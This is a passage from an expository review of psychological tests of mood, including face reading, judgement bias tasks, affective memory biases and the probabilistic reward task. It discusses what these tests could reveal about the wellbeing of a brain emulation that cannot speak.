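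A later meta-analysis of 23 studies, with 516 depressed people and 614 others, suggests that the problem grows with the severity of the depression. *Objective and subjective emotional face classification in non-clinical depression*, by Jennings, Boateng and colleagues, describes that result and adds an experiment comparing 46 people who had very high scores on a depression questionnaire with 50 who scored 0 or 1. The two groups were equally good at naming happy faces. They then rated a wider range of expressions on a line from negative to positive, and the depressed group gave lower ratings to all five of the clearly positive expressions, such as amused, joking and relaxed. The average standardized difference was 0.54, though comparing such extreme groups probably makes the effect look larger than it would in the general population.

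Someone can thus know that a face is happy and still see it as less positive than other people do. Rating faces on a line takes only a few more minutes and doesn't require naming emotions, so it would be a sensible test to add for an emulation, especially one that has trouble finding words.

### Antidepressants may change face reading before mood

Antidepressants usually take weeks to lift someone's mood. Harmer, Goodwin and Cowen (2009), in *Why do antidepressants take so long to work*, propose that the drugs act early on the balance between positive and negative emotional processing, and that mood improves later, as people gradually learn from experiences that now seem more positive.

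In *Effect of acute antidepressant administration on negative affective bias in depressed patients*, Harmer, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2009) looked for an early change in emotional bias. They gave 33 depressed patients and 31 healthy people either a placebo or a single 4-milligram dose of reboxetine, an antidepressant that acts on noradrenaline, and nobody knew who had received which. Three hours later, the depressed patients on placebo were worse than healthy people at recognising happy faces. They were also slower to respond to positive words about personality and remembered fewer of them. Reboxetine reversed these biases, although the patients did not yet report feeling better. The patient groups were small, at about 16 people each.

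Kaltenboeck, Ruzickova and colleagues (2021), in *No antidepressant-like acute effects of bright light on emotional information processing*, note that researchers have found similar early shifts with several antidepressants, in both patients and healthy volunteers. In their own experiment, they gave 49 healthy people an hour of either bright light, an effective treatment for depression, or a sham treatment, and found no such shift in responses to faces or words. Bright light may work through a different mechanism, or one session may be too little. Either way, a treatment could still help an emulation even if the emulation's face score did not change at first.

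Changes in brain chemistry do not always affect the task either. Martens and colleagues gave some of 74 healthy men tolcapone, a drug that slows the breakdown of dopamine in the front of the brain. It changed neither how they read faces nor the mood they reported. This is mildly reassuring about small errors in a simulated dopamine system, but omitting the system entirely would be a far larger change.

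Therapy without drugs can also change how people read faces. In *Online behavioural activation during the COVID-19 pandemic decreases depression* (Ruzickova, Carson and colleagues, 2021), 68 people with low mood received either four weeks of help with planning worthwhile activities or no treatment. At week four, the treated group was less depressed than the untreated group (a standardized difference of 0.66) and had become less accurate at recognising negative faces. Because both differences appeared at the same time, they do not show that the bias changed first. But in the treated group, people who had improved more at recognising positive faces by week two tended to be less depressed at week four (a correlation of −0.41 in about 30 people).

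If the early shift is real, a tester who finds that an emulation has started to see faces as happier should not assume that it feels better. Its mood might improve weeks later or not at all. The makers could simulate a dose of an antidepressant and look for the shift, but only if the emulation modelled the chemicals the drug acts on. If the shift did not appear, they could not easily tell whether the emulation was resistant to the drug or the simulation of the drug was wrong.

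### Using early changes to guide treatment

If face reading changes early in people who will later recover, doctors might use it to spot a drug that isn't working. *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* (Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues, 2021) reports the PReDicT trial, which tested this with 913 depressed patients in five European countries. The patients did the face task and a depression questionnaire before they started an antidepressant and again after a week. An algorithm used the changes to predict whether each patient would respond to the drug.

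For half the patients, doctors received the prediction and advice to adjust the treatment if it looked unlikely to work. Within two weeks, they changed the medication of 65 percent of the patients with a poor prediction, compared with 20 percent of similar patients in the other half, who received usual care. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by at least half in 55.9 percent of the guided group and 51.8 percent of the usual-care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

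The guided group did have slightly less anxiety at week eight, by 0.68 points on a 21-point scale, and better everyday functioning at week 24, though the difference in functioning had faded by week 48. Patients could work out which group they were in, and several of the researchers worked for or owned shares in the companies behind the test. *The cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment* (Perić, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) found almost identical gains in health-related quality of life in the two groups over 24 weeks. It estimated a 46 to 59 percent probability that the test was worth its cost.

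The algorithm's predictions were right only 57.5 percent of the time. Always predicting a response would have been right nearly as often, since a little over half of the patients responded. The algorithm also used the questionnaire answers, so the trial cannot show how much the face task contributed. This is discouraging for emulations, because their makers would need to judge the mood of one individual, which the trial shows is hard even with a questionnaire.

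### Depressed patients with normal face scores

Ramli and colleagues tested 54 patients who were still depressed despite taking antidepressants and 45 healthy people. The patients averaged 19.5 on a clinician-rated depression scale and the healthy group 0.7. The two groups did not differ significantly on the face task in accuracy, speed, wrong answers, discriminability or response bias.

The same patients did differ from healthy people on two tasks with words. In the word categorization task, personality words such as "cheerful" or "hostile" appear for half a second each, and people indicate whether they would like or dislike to be described that way. Healthy people took 0.92 seconds on average for positive words and 1.09 seconds for negative ones. The patients took 1.01 and 1.03 seconds, so they had lost most of the usual speed advantage for positive words. In a surprise recall test later,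 people have four minutes to remember as many of the words as they can. Healthy people recalled 5.8 positive words and the patients 4.7. The groups did not differ reliably in how many negative words they recalled.

The drugs may have corrected the patients' reading of faces without lifting their mood, or the study may have been too small. A study of this size has only about a one in eight chance of detecting the small difference in accuracy that Dalili and colleagues found. Ramli and colleagues had calculated that 24 people would be enough, based on the much larger effect on happy faces in the reboxetine experiment. The results on words also need repeating, because the team compared about fifteen measures across the battery and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons.

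A normal face score would therefore be weak evidence that an emulation was well. If its language and memory were intact, the word tasks would be worth adding. The categorization task compares two reaction times, so a fixed delay in the emulation's responses would cancel out. But if the emulation had aphasia, slow or wrong answers might only show that it had trouble reading the words.

### Training people to see happier faces

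If a negative reading of faces helps to keep people depressed, correcting it should improve their mood. Penton-Voak and colleagues tested this in 190 volunteers who all had raised depression scores, though most came from the general population. The volunteers did the short happy-sad task once a day for five days. In the training group, the computer found each person's balance point and then counted "happy" as the correct answer for the two nearest faces that the person had been calling sad. The control group received feedback that matched their existing answers. Neither the volunteers nor the testers knew who was in which group.

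The training changed how people judged faces, and six weeks later the trained group's balance point was still almost three faces further towards "happy" than the control group's on the 15-face scale. But the groups' depression scores differed by only 0.35 points on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 63. The margin of error, from about 2.4 points in one direction to 3.1 in the other, rules out the five-point benefit the researchers had considered worthwhile. They also found no improvement on a behavioural measure of motivation and persistence.

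The researchers' brain scans suggest that the training does more than teach people a new rule about which button to press. In a separate experiment, 35 people lay in a scanner after the same training or the control task and judged whether faces were male or female. Trained people had a stronger response in the left amygdala to happy faces relative to sad ones, even though they were not judging emotion and had not seen the faces before. *Emotion recognition training using composite faces generalises across identities* also reports that the training carries over to different people's faces, though not for every emotion. The change may not extend to people's dealings with friends and colleagues, however, where it would need to make a difference.

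Alternatively, reading faces negatively may be a sign of low mood rather than a cause. Penton-Voak and colleagues say that their results give little support to a causal role for this bias, but they think it would be premature to rule one out. Other biases may matter more, and the results might differ in patients with a diagnosis. A small trial with patients also gives little support to a causal role. Preis, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Training emotion recognition in depression*, gave 40 depressed outpatients one session of either training in recognising emotions or a sham exercise. According to Simply Psychology's *Training the Depressed Brain to Read Emotions*, the trained patients became much better at recognising emotions, but two weeks later their depression had improved no more than the other group's. The training aimed to improve accuracy, though, and a single session may be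 too little to affect mood.

Scores on face tests can improve while mood stays the same, so an emulation's makers should keep emotional faces out of any tuning of its visual system. The tester should also give no feedback during the test, because five short sessions of feedback shifted people's answers for six weeks.

### How far the parallel with animals goes

The face task came from human psychology, and researchers do not use it with rats. Like the judgement bias task, it presents something ambiguous and measures whether the answer favours the better or the worse interpretation. A face halfway between happy and sad is similar to a tone halfway between two learned tones, because neither has a correct answer.

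The two tasks differ greatly, however. An animal learns what the tones mean during the experiment, and it can miss out on food or receive something unpleasant if it chooses wrongly. People have been reading faces all their lives, and they usually gain or lose nothing by calling one sad. They could also do so without expecting anything bad to happen. Findings about how stress or drugs change an animal's response to a halfway tone are therefore poor evidence about how they would change an emulation's reading of faces.

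These differences give the face task two practical advantages. It needs no reward, so an emulation that no longer cared about points or music could still take it, if it was willing to answer. It also requires no new learning, so it could suit an emulation with a poor memory for recent events. But the task works only if the original person's lifelong skill at reading faces survived the scan.

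## Choices about ambiguous signals and memories of reward

People and animals learn what the signals mean during the judgement bias task, so it doesn't rely on skills built up over a lifetime. An emulation that had lost the ability to read faces could still take the test if it could tell two tones apart and learn which button goes with each.

### Rats and ambiguous tones

Animal welfare researchers published the first version of this test in 2004. They trained rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to leave it alone when they heard another, to avoid a burst of white noise. Some of the rats then moved to unpredictable housing, where they might find their bedding damp, their cage tilted or a strange rat inside. When the researchers played tones with a pitch between the two, these rats were slower to press the lever than rats in ordinary housing and tended to press it less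 often, as if they expected food less.

A rat that does not press the lever may expect noise, or it may be tired or not hungry. The researchers checked for this and found no difference between the groups in how fast they ate free pellets, how much sugar solution they drank or how active they were. *Modelling cognitive affective biases in major depressive disorder using rodents* (Hales, Stuart and colleagues, 2014) still identifies a possible flaw in any design that treats doing nothing as an answer. In later versions, the animal presses one lever for the better outcome and another for the worse one. This design would also suit an emulation, because a faulty link to its virtual hand could otherwise be mistaken for pessimism.

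In a two-lever experiment, Parker, Paul and colleagues (2014, *Housing conditions affect rat responses to two types of ambiguity*) taught 16 rats that one tone meant two food pellets and another meant one, then put half of them in unpredictable housing for four weeks. The rats in ordinary housing made the more pessimistic choices, contrary to the researchers' assumption that the rats in unpredictable housing would feel worse. The rats in ordinary housing also behaved more anxiously in an open arena and on a raised maze, so the task's results matched those of the other anxiety tests. Perhaps the changes relieved the boredom of a laboratory cage, but the rats could not report how they felt.

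Parker and colleagues counted 12 earlier rat studies, 10 of which found the predicted change. The other two matter for an emulation because its makers might also misjudge which conditions it finds unpleasant.

### The human version

*Translating a rodent measure of negative bias into humans* (Aylward, Hales and colleagues, 2019) adapts a two-lever rat task for people. A person hears a tone for one second and presses one of two keys. One key is correct for a low tone of 500 hertz and the other for a high tone of 1000 hertz. A correct answer wins £1 for one tone and £4 for the other, and which tone is worth more varies from person to person. A wrong or slow answer leads to a wait of about three seconds, copied from the rat task.

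After 20 practice trials, people hear 120 tones: 40 low, 40 high and 40 ambiguous ones at 750 hertz, halfway between. They are instructed to press the key for the closest tone if they hear an unclear one. The computer counts the £4 key as correct on a random half of the ambiguous trials and the £1 key on the other half. The score is the share of ambiguous tones for which the person presses the £4 key.

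Aylward and colleagues tested 30 unmedicated people who met the criteria for a mood or anxiety disorder in a clinical interview, and 47 who had never had one. Both groups got more than 93 percent of the clear tones right, so they could hear the difference and knew the rules. But the people with a disorder chose the £4 key for 42 percent of the ambiguous tones (about 17 out of 40), while the other group chose it for 53 percent (about 21 out of 40).

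The standardized difference was about 0.7, far larger than the 0.16 that Dalili and colleagues found for accuracy with faces. The groups still overlapped a good deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with symptoms would score lower than one without them about 70 percent of the time.

The team also tried to produce the bias in healthy people by frightening them. Forty-seven volunteers, nearly all from the first experiment, did the task with electrodes on one wrist. They could receive an unpleasant electric shock at any moment while the screen was red, whatever they pressed, but were safe while it was blue. They rated their anxiety at 4.9 out of 10 under threat and 1.6 when safe. They chose the £4 key slightly less often under threat, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

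One explanation is that the task responds to lasting distress but not to a passing scare. Experiments with rats fit this, since several weeks of stress changed their choices and brief restraint did not. Alternatively, the volunteers had done the task before, which may have made their choices harder to change, or the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. If brief fear doesn't affect results on the task, an emulation that was merely nervous about its first test would not look depressed. The task might then also miss short periods of severe distress.

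### A weaker link in larger samples

Two much larger online studies found the same kind of bias, but far weaker. Daniel-Watanabe, McLaughlin and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between a Directly Translated Cognitive Measure of Negative Bias*, replaced the tones with vertical and horizontal lines and used a sloping line as the ambiguous signal. In 990 people, the correlation between high-reward choices and scores on a depression questionnaire was −0.13, so the two measures shared less than 2 percent of their variation. The standardized difference between the 170 people with the most severe symptoms and 197 with almost none was 0.3, less than half of what Aylward and colleagues had found.

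Older people and people with lower scores on a reasoning test also chose the high reward less often. The link with reasoning was about as strong as the link with depression.

Davidson, Neville and colleagues (2026) registered the main analysis for *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* before collecting any data. Their 516 participants, all in the UK, saw patches of stripes, each for a quarter of a second, and said whether each patch tilted left or right. One direction was worth £4 and the other £1, in imaginary money. Clear patches tilted by 3.2 degrees and ambiguous ones by 0.05 degrees, too little for people to judge reliably. In a pilot, many people had favoured one key whatever they saw, so the team swapped the rewards halfway through. Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires about depression and anxiety over the past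 two weeks, and about dispositional pessimism, a lasting tendency to expect things to go badly.

The average participant chose the £4 answer for 60 percent of the ambiguous patches. Each extra point on the depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 24, predicted a drop of 0.3 percentage points in that share. A rise of 10 points, from no symptoms to the usual cut-off for moderate depression, therefore predicts a drop of only 3 percentage points, or from 72 to about 68 of 120 choices. That is less than a quarter of the share's standard deviation, which was 13 percentage points. Of two people 10 points apart on the questionnaire, the more depressed one would have the lower share only about 56 percent of the time.

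Men chose the £4 answer 63 percent of the time and women 56 percent, a gap more than twice the drop predicted by a depression score 10 points higher. Being 30 years older predicted about the same drop as those 10 points. Davidson and colleagues had not planned to study age and sex, and Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues found no sex difference, so these results need repeating. But they are a good reason to compare an emulation with the person it was copied from rather than with the average person.

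The link with anxiety was as strong as the link with depression, and people who scored high on one questionnaire usually scored high on the other (a correlation of 0.81). When the team put all three questionnaires into one analysis, none had a detectable effect independent of the others. A low score is therefore at best a sign of general distress.

Davidson and colleagues expected the choices to be linked to dispositional pessimism but found no link. They suggest that researchers may need to call the choices positively or negatively biased instead of optimistic or pessimistic. An emulation that kept choosing the smaller reward would not necessarily believe that its future was bleak.

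### Pessimism or indifference to the reward

Researchers usually treat an even split of answers to the ambiguous signal as unbiased, but splitting answers evenly doesn't win the most money. In Aylward and colleagues' version, someone who always pressed the £4 key for the ambiguous tone would be right half the time and win £2 per tone on average, compared with 50p for always pressing the £1 key. This may help explain why people who reason well choose the high reward more often. Davidson and colleagues likewise suspect that logic can partly override emotional bias. An emulation that had worked out this strategy, or remembered it from before the scan, might often choose the high reward no matter how bad it felt.

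The difference in reward also means that an emulation could score lower just because it no longer cared about money. The invented example below shows how many times each player presses the £4 key when each kind of tone is played 40 times.

| | Clear £4 tone | Ambiguous tone | Clear £1 tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 24 | 2 |
| Emulation that leans towards the worse outcome | 38 | 16 | 2 |
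| Emulation that follows the rules but values £4 no more than £1 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Emulation with a link that makes 30 percent of presses random | 33 | 23 | 7 |

The clear tones expose the faulty link but not the indifferent emulation, which still answers them correctly. When it is unsure, it has no reason to favour either key, so its score drops from 60 to 50 percent, more than three times the drop that 10 points of depression predicts. Only a score well below 50 percent suggests that the emulation is actively leaning towards the worse outcome, and only if it does not simply prefer the key for that outcome.

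The small effect in the online studies might therefore reflect less interest in the £4 rather than a more pessimistic reading of the signal. Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues suggest that a task with only rewards may detect depression for this reason. The money was imaginary in both studies, which could also have weakened the link with mood.

For an emulation, the tester could replace the money with a long and a short extract of music that the original person loved, and could first check that the emulation chooses the long extract when the signal is unambiguous. Versions of the test that use an unpleasant noise may be more sensitive to anxiety, but they would be hard to justify for an emulation that might already be suffering.

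### A bias that appears while people decide

The drift-diffusion model can show whether people lean towards the £1 key before the tone begins (the starting point) or weigh the tone differently (the drift rate). Davidson and colleagues expected distressed people to have a lower starting point, because they would anticipate the worse outcome before the stimulus.

The results went against this. Distressed people had a lower drift rate and no detectable shift in starting point in the studies by Davidson and colleagues and by Aylward and colleagues. In Aylward and colleagues' study, the evidence drifted slightly towards the high reward in people without symptoms and towards the low reward in people with them. Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues also found a lower drift rate in more depressed people, but their simplified model had no adjustable starting point, so their study cannot help decide between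 the explanations. Davidson and colleagues had not planned their modelling in advance and call the results exploratory.

The drift rate adds little to the share of high-reward choices as a measure of a person's bias, because the two are so closely correlated (0.96 in Davidson and colleagues' study and above 0.98 in Aylward and colleagues'). The reaction times do add evidence against the idea that people begin a decision already leaning toward one answer.

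That could help a tester spot some faults in an emulation. If the emulation had a head start towards one key, the most likely cause would be a preference for that key or a fault in its movements, and the tester could swap the keys to check. A constant lag in the link should make little difference, because the model counts it as part of the time needed to see the signal and press the button. A lag that varied from one press to the next would be more harmful, since the model relies on the spread of reaction times. The tester still couldn't tell from a low drift rate whether the emulation was distressed or just indifferent to the larger reward.

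### How much one person's score changes

People answer consistently within a single session. Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues split each person's answers to the ambiguous line into random halves and found a reliability of 0.92 between the halves. This does not measure whether the same person would score similarly on another day.

In *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks*, Pike, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 58 adults do the task twice, at least two weeks apart, with a medium-sized circle as the ambiguous signal. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.484, and a related measure that also counts any general rise or fall in scores was 0.488. The parameters of the drift-diffusion model were no more reliable than the simple share of choices. A person's parameters from one session predicted their choices in the other no better than the group's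 average parameters did.

Some of the change may have been real. People's moods can shift in two weeks, but Pike and colleagues gave the mood questionnaires only at the first session, so they could not check whether moods had shifted. Some people may also have changed their strategy, for example after noticing that the key with the larger reward was the better bet.

This is a serious problem for an emulation. If scores vary from person to person as much as in Davidson and colleagues' study, the difference between an unchanged person's scores at two sittings would have a standard deviation of about 0.13, more than four times the drop that a 10-point higher depression score predicts. The score would move by more than 0.26 about one time in 20. Averaging over several sittings would help. The average of four would have a reliability of about 0.79 by the standard formula for repeated measurements,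 provided that practice did not change how people played. The original person would also have to take the test several times before the scan, preferably in both good and bad weeks, and report how they felt each time.

### What a weak link means for those who cannot speak

Davidson and colleagues conclude that if mood and choices really are only weakly related, a change in an animal's choices can reveal only a little about how it feels. People can report their feelings, though imperfectly, and those reports are only weakly related to their choices in the task. With an animal, the researcher has to infer the mood from the treatment and then interpret the choices in light of that inference. Many animal studies are also too small to detect a weak effect reliably.

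The best evidence for judgement bias tasks comes from the more than 200 animal studies that have used them, taken together. Davidson and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one of drug treatments and one of other changes such as housing, which found small to moderate effects in the predicted direction. Animal researchers also deliberately change the animals' conditions and compare otherwise similar groups, whereas the people in an online study differ in age, reasoning, attitude to risk and much else besides mood. The questionnaires may also partly explain the weak link in humans, since they cover two weeks and the task measures choices on one day.

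Davidson and colleagues accept that the task responds to changes in mood but think it measures them imprecisely. They recommend using it alongside other behavioural and physical measures, which seems right. The two sides of the argument have different consequences for an emulation that cannot speak.

The weak link between test scores and mood in humans limits what an emulation's makers could learn from a single score. Like someone testing a rat, they would have no report of mood to check the score against. A normal score would not mean that the emulation felt well, and a low one would not be enough to diagnose low mood. The meta-analyses do not solve this problem, because they concern averages over groups of animals and there may be only one emulation.

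The animal studies suggest a better way to use the task. The makers could test the emulation repeatedly before and after improving its surroundings or treatment. If its score rose after the change, fell when the change lapsed and rose again when they restored it, that would be stronger evidence than any comparison with other people. The makers would also know how the original's scores had moved with its reported mood, which no one knows about a rat.

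Robinson (2018), in *Translational new approaches for investigating mood disorders in rodents*, reports that single doses of ordinary antidepressants usually left rats' judgement bias unchanged, while repeated doses slowly made it more positive. Ketamine, which can relieve depression within hours, shifted it after one dose. The bias in rats therefore changes on roughly the same schedule as patients' reports of feeling better, whereas results on the face task can change weeks earlier. If people show the same pattern, a shift on the judgement bias task would be better evidence that an emulation's mood had improved than a shift on the face task.

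In *The development of translational tasks for preclinical psychedelic research in psychiatry*, Robinson (2025) calls the drug results mixed, though mostly in line with the drugs' effects on mood. Long training is also a concern, because rats may start answering out of habit. Parker and colleagues cite two-lever versions with punishments that took from about four weeks to two months to teach. People given instructions learn the human version in a few minutes. An emulation with severe aphasia would need to learn by demonstration and trial and error, and no one knows how long that would take.

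### Remembered rewards in rats

Unlike the judgement bias task, the affective bias test measures the effect of a past mood.

*Rapid-acting antidepressant drugs modulate affective bias in rats* (Hinchcliffe, Stuart and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Over four sessions, a rat learns that it can find a food pellet by digging in one material, such as sawdust, and an identical pellet by digging in another. The researchers give the rat a drug or put it under stress before the sessions with one material, but not before the sessions with the other. They vary the materials and the order between rats. Later they offer both materials together 30 times and reward the choices at random, so that the rat learns as little as possible from the test. A rat with no bias would choose each material about 15 times.

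Rats given a stress hormone or an anxiety-causing drug during learning later avoided the material they had learned about in that state. Antidepressants and extra company produce the opposite bias, according to Robinson's 2018 review. The rats appear to remember the same food pellet as worth less if they felt bad when they found it.

This makes the test depend heavily on memory, so Hinchcliffe and colleagues checked whether ketamine impaired it. A low dose shortly before the choice removed the rats' negative bias, but the rats might have forgotten what they had learned. The team therefore taught rats in a normal state that one material hid two pellets and the other only one. After the same low dose, rats still preferred the material with two pellets, so their memory was working. A high dose weakened this preference as well, which suggested a general memory problem.

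An emulation would need the same control. If it showed no preference between two equal rewards, the tester could check whether it remembered which of two unequal rewards was larger. But a failure on the control would not always mean its memory was damaged. Robinson reports that rats with a history of early adversity, or long treatment with drugs that can cause depression in people, failed to develop the usual preference for the larger reward. Most of these rats still preferred sugar water to plain water, so they could apparently enjoy a reward even though they did not learn to favour the signal that predicted more of it.

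### Remembered wins and losses in people

The nearest human counterpart uses a Wheel of Fortune to change people's moods. In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, Pulcu, Guinea and colleagues (2024) had healthy volunteers learn by trial and error which of two abstract shapes was more likely to earn 2p. The volunteers then won or lost a large sum on the wheel and learned about more pairs of shapes. They repeated this on other days with new shapes and a different result on the wheel. At least 24 hours after the last learning session, they saw the shapes in many combinations and chose the one they thought had paid more often. They received no feedback on these choices, which affected their final payment.

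As intended, people felt happier after a win on the wheel and less happy after a loss, and the effect lasted until they had finished learning. The wheel did not change how well they learned which shape was better, so any later preference was more likely to come from how they remembered the shapes than from how well they had learned.

Pulcu and colleagues ran two studies, with 45 and 74 volunteers, and tested memory twice in the smaller one and once in the larger. People generally preferred shapes they had learned about after a win to shapes that had been rewarded equally often but were learned about after a loss. The effect was clearest for shapes that were often rewarded. It was statistically significant in two of the three tests, though only just in one of them (p = 0.014 and p = 0.047). The team estimated the effect by fitting a model to all the choices, because only a small share of the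 possible pairings compared equally good shapes.

The evidence on depression is even weaker. Across both studies, depression scores were unrelated to the size of the bias. But the volunteers were healthy and their average scores were very low, so we can conclude little about people with depression. The wheel changes excitement as well as mood, and the team could not separate their effects. A person who has just lost some money is also in a very different situation from a rat under the influence of a stress hormone for a whole learning session.

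Pupil size may be a second measure. In the smaller study, people whose choices favoured the shapes learned after a win also tended to have wider pupils after choosing those shapes, relative to the other shapes (a correlation of 0.36 in 38 people). Noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine all influence pupil size, so an emulation that lacked them might have no meaningful pupil response.

Although the human evidence is weak, a test of this kind could be useful for an emulation that cannot speak, because it might show which of two past conditions felt worse. Suppose its makers wanted to know whether it preferred a quiet virtual room or one with regular visitors. They could teach it to link a different shape with a reward in each room, keeping the rewards equal, and let it choose between the shapes a day later in a neutral place. If it consistently chose the shape from the room with visitors,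 that would suggest it had felt better there.

With only one emulation, the makers could not balance the order of the settings across a group, as researchers do with rats. They would have to repeat the test with new shapes and the settings in reverse order, to check that the emulation was not just choosing the shape it had seen most recently. They should also use settings that it would experience anyway, and not make it miserable for the sake of a comparison. Even a reliable preference would be relative, because an emulation that felt terrible in both settings could still prefer the shape from the slightly better one. An emulation that felt equally bad in both would show no preference.

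## The probabilistic reward task

In the judgement bias task, someone who picks the smaller reward may expect the worse outcome or may just not care about the larger one. The probabilistic reward task tests the second possibility more directly. It measures whether people come to favour the answer that is rewarded more often, without being told which one that is. They only have to judge lengths and press one of two keys, so the task could suit an emulation that cannot speak. Rats and marmosets have learned versions of it.

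### How a session runs

In *Toward an Objective Characterization of an Anhedonic Phenotype*, Pizzagalli, Jahn and O'Shea (2005) gave the task to 62 Harvard students. Each trial starts with an asterisk in the middle of the screen. A cartoon face with no mouth then appears, and half a second later a mouth flashes on it for 100 milliseconds. The mouth is either 11.5 or 13 millimetres long, and the person presses one key for short and another for long. A session has three blocks of 100 trials, with 50 short and 50 long mouths in each block, and takes about half an hour.

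In each block, 40 correct answers earn 5 cents each. Thirty of these rewards are for correctly identifying one mouth (the rich one) and ten are for the other (the lean one). Which mouth is rich varies from person to person. People know that some correct answers will earn nothing, but they do not know about the imbalance. The screen shows no message after a wrong answer or an unrewarded correct one, so they cannot tell the two apart. If someone gets a trial wrong when a reward is due, the computer saves the reward for their next correct answer to the same mouth. Nearly everyone therefore receives about three rich rewards for every lean one.

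The difference between the mouths is deliberately small because people favor the better-paid answer mainly when they are unsure which mouth appeared. The designers chose the lengths and timing after long pilot testing, so that people would get about 75 to 85 percent of the answers right.

An emulation might remember the original person's sessions and know from the start that one mouth is rewarded more often. The tester should at least switch the two mouths' reward rates, so that a habit from the earlier sessions would reduce the measured bias and not be mistaken for a new one.

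### Scoring two blocks

Researchers add 0.5 to each of the four counts in the earlier formulas for response bias and discriminability. Otherwise, the formulas would be undefined when someone makes no mistakes with one of the mouths.

Suppose a player gets 42 of the 50 rich mouths and 32 of the 50 lean ones right, and so makes 8 mistakes with the rich mouth and 18 with the lean one. The scores are:

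response bias = ½ log₁₀ [(42.5 × 18.5) ÷ (8.5 × 32.5)] = ½ log₁₀ 2.85 = 0.23

discriminability = ½ log₁₀ [(42.5 × 32.5) ÷ (8.5 × 18.5)] = ½ log₁₀ 8.78 = 0.47

The table compares this with a second invented block.

| | Rich right (of 50) | Lean right (of 50) | Total right | Response bias | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 42 | 32 | 74 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Second block | 38 | 36 | 74 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

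The player gets 74 answers right in each block and tells the mouths apart about equally well in both. In the first block, most of the mistakes are lean mouths that the player calls rich, while in the second the mistakes are spread almost evenly. Averaged over the two mouths, the odds of pressing the rich key are about 1.7 to 1 in the first block and 1.1 to 1 in the second. If the first block came from the original and the second from the emulation, the tester might suspect that the reward had lost its appeal. Poor eyesight would be an unlikely explanation, because it would also have lowered discriminability.

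Chance could also explain the gap. With only 100 presses in a block, a player whose habits had not changed would show a difference this large between two blocks about one time in five. If each score were the average of three blocks, a difference this large would occur about one time in 40.

The bias score also becomes erratic when someone makes almost no mistakes. A player who gets every rich mouth right and misses one lean mouth has a response bias of 0.24, which looks healthy. If the one mistake is on a rich mouth instead, the bias is −0.24. An emulation whose simulated eyes received a sharper image than the original person's eyes did could make so few mistakes that its score would be unreliable. The tester would need to make the mouths more alike until the emulation's accuracy matched the original's.

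### The founding studies

The students' average response bias rose from 0.08 in the first block to 0.14 in the second and third. Among the 21 students with the fewest symptoms on a depression questionnaire, it rose from 0.09 in the first block to 0.21 in the third. Among the 15 with scores of 16 or more, it did not rise, although they could tell the mouths apart as well as the low-symptom group did.

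Twenty-five students came back about five weeks later. Those whose bias had grown least in the first session tended to have more symptoms of depression at the second (correlation of −0.46). But growth in bias was almost unrelated to scores on two longer questionnaires about anhedonia (−0.06 for each). The bias also shrank over the session in 36 percent of the students, more than had high depression scores.

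The first test with patients, *Reduced hedonic capacity in major depressive disorder* (Pizzagalli, Iosifescu and colleagues, 2009), gave a clearer result. It compared 23 unmedicated people with depression with 25 controls. The patients had a lower response bias, with a standardized difference of about 0.7, and the groups did not differ in discriminability. The patients also answered more slowly (0.68 seconds against 0.54), but adjusting for speed did not remove the difference in bias.

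The team then looked at how each answer depended on the previous trial. Just after a reward for the rich mouth, patients and controls were equally likely to mistake a lean mouth for a rich one. When a correct answer to the rich mouth had earned nothing, patients were less likely than controls to make this mistake. After a reward for the lean mouth, patients were more likely than controls to call a rich mouth lean. The team concluded that patients responded normally to single rewards but were worse at combining rewards over many trials. Someone like this might enjoy an evening with friends but not become keener to arrange another.

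Patients with more anhedonia tended to have lower bias, as the team had expected, but the correlation (−0.31) was too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of 23. Anhedonia did correlate (0.52) with a narrower measure, how often patients missed the rich mouth after an unrewarded correct answer to it. But the team examined eight such correlations, and this one would not be significant after a strict correction for that number.

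The student study also found the difference in how much the bias grew, while the patient study found it in the overall level of bias, because the controls had already developed a bias by the end of the first block. A tester should decide beforehand which score to compare, since choosing afterward makes it easier to find a difference by chance.

### Pooled results and a failed replication

*Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers* (Halahakoon, Kieslich and colleagues, 2020) pooled 48 studies of reward tasks with 3,154 participants. Six of the studies measured reward bias, in 447 depressed people and 230 healthy volunteers. The standardized difference between the two groups was 0.644 in these six studies, the largest for any of the four kinds of reward measure compared, and 0.345 across all 48 studies.

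The six results varied a great deal, and the team estimated that 75 percent of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The true effects seemed to have a standard deviation of about 0.4 around their average. If they follow a bell curve, the true effect would be zero or reversed in about one in 20 similar studies. Leaving out one study raised the average to 0.784 and reduced the inconsistency, but did not remove it. Six studies were too few to check whether others with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

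Age may matter as well. Four of the 48 studies included only elderly people, and together they found no detectable difference between depressed and healthy participants (−0.127, with a margin of error from −0.555 to 0.300). These results are for reward tasks in general, so they are only indirect evidence about this one. Age is relevant to emulations because scanning would probably destroy the brain, so the first volunteers may well be old or terminally ill. An emulation of an old person's brain might score normally on a reward task even if it were depressed.

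Money may also be worth more to people who have less of it. Depressed people have lower household incomes on average, and none of the 48 studies adjusted for income, so some may have underestimated the effect of depression.

Pizzagalli is a co-author of most of the research described here, so independent tests are especially valuable. FORRT's *Toward an objective characterization of an anhedonic phenotype*, an entry in its atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the student study, by Blain and colleagues in 2021, which it records as a failure. Blain's team found no significant link between reward sensitivity and depression, though the title of their paper reports a link with extraversion. An extraverted original might therefore have a high bias in any mood, which is another reason to test the original before the scan.

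### Valuing a reward and learning from it

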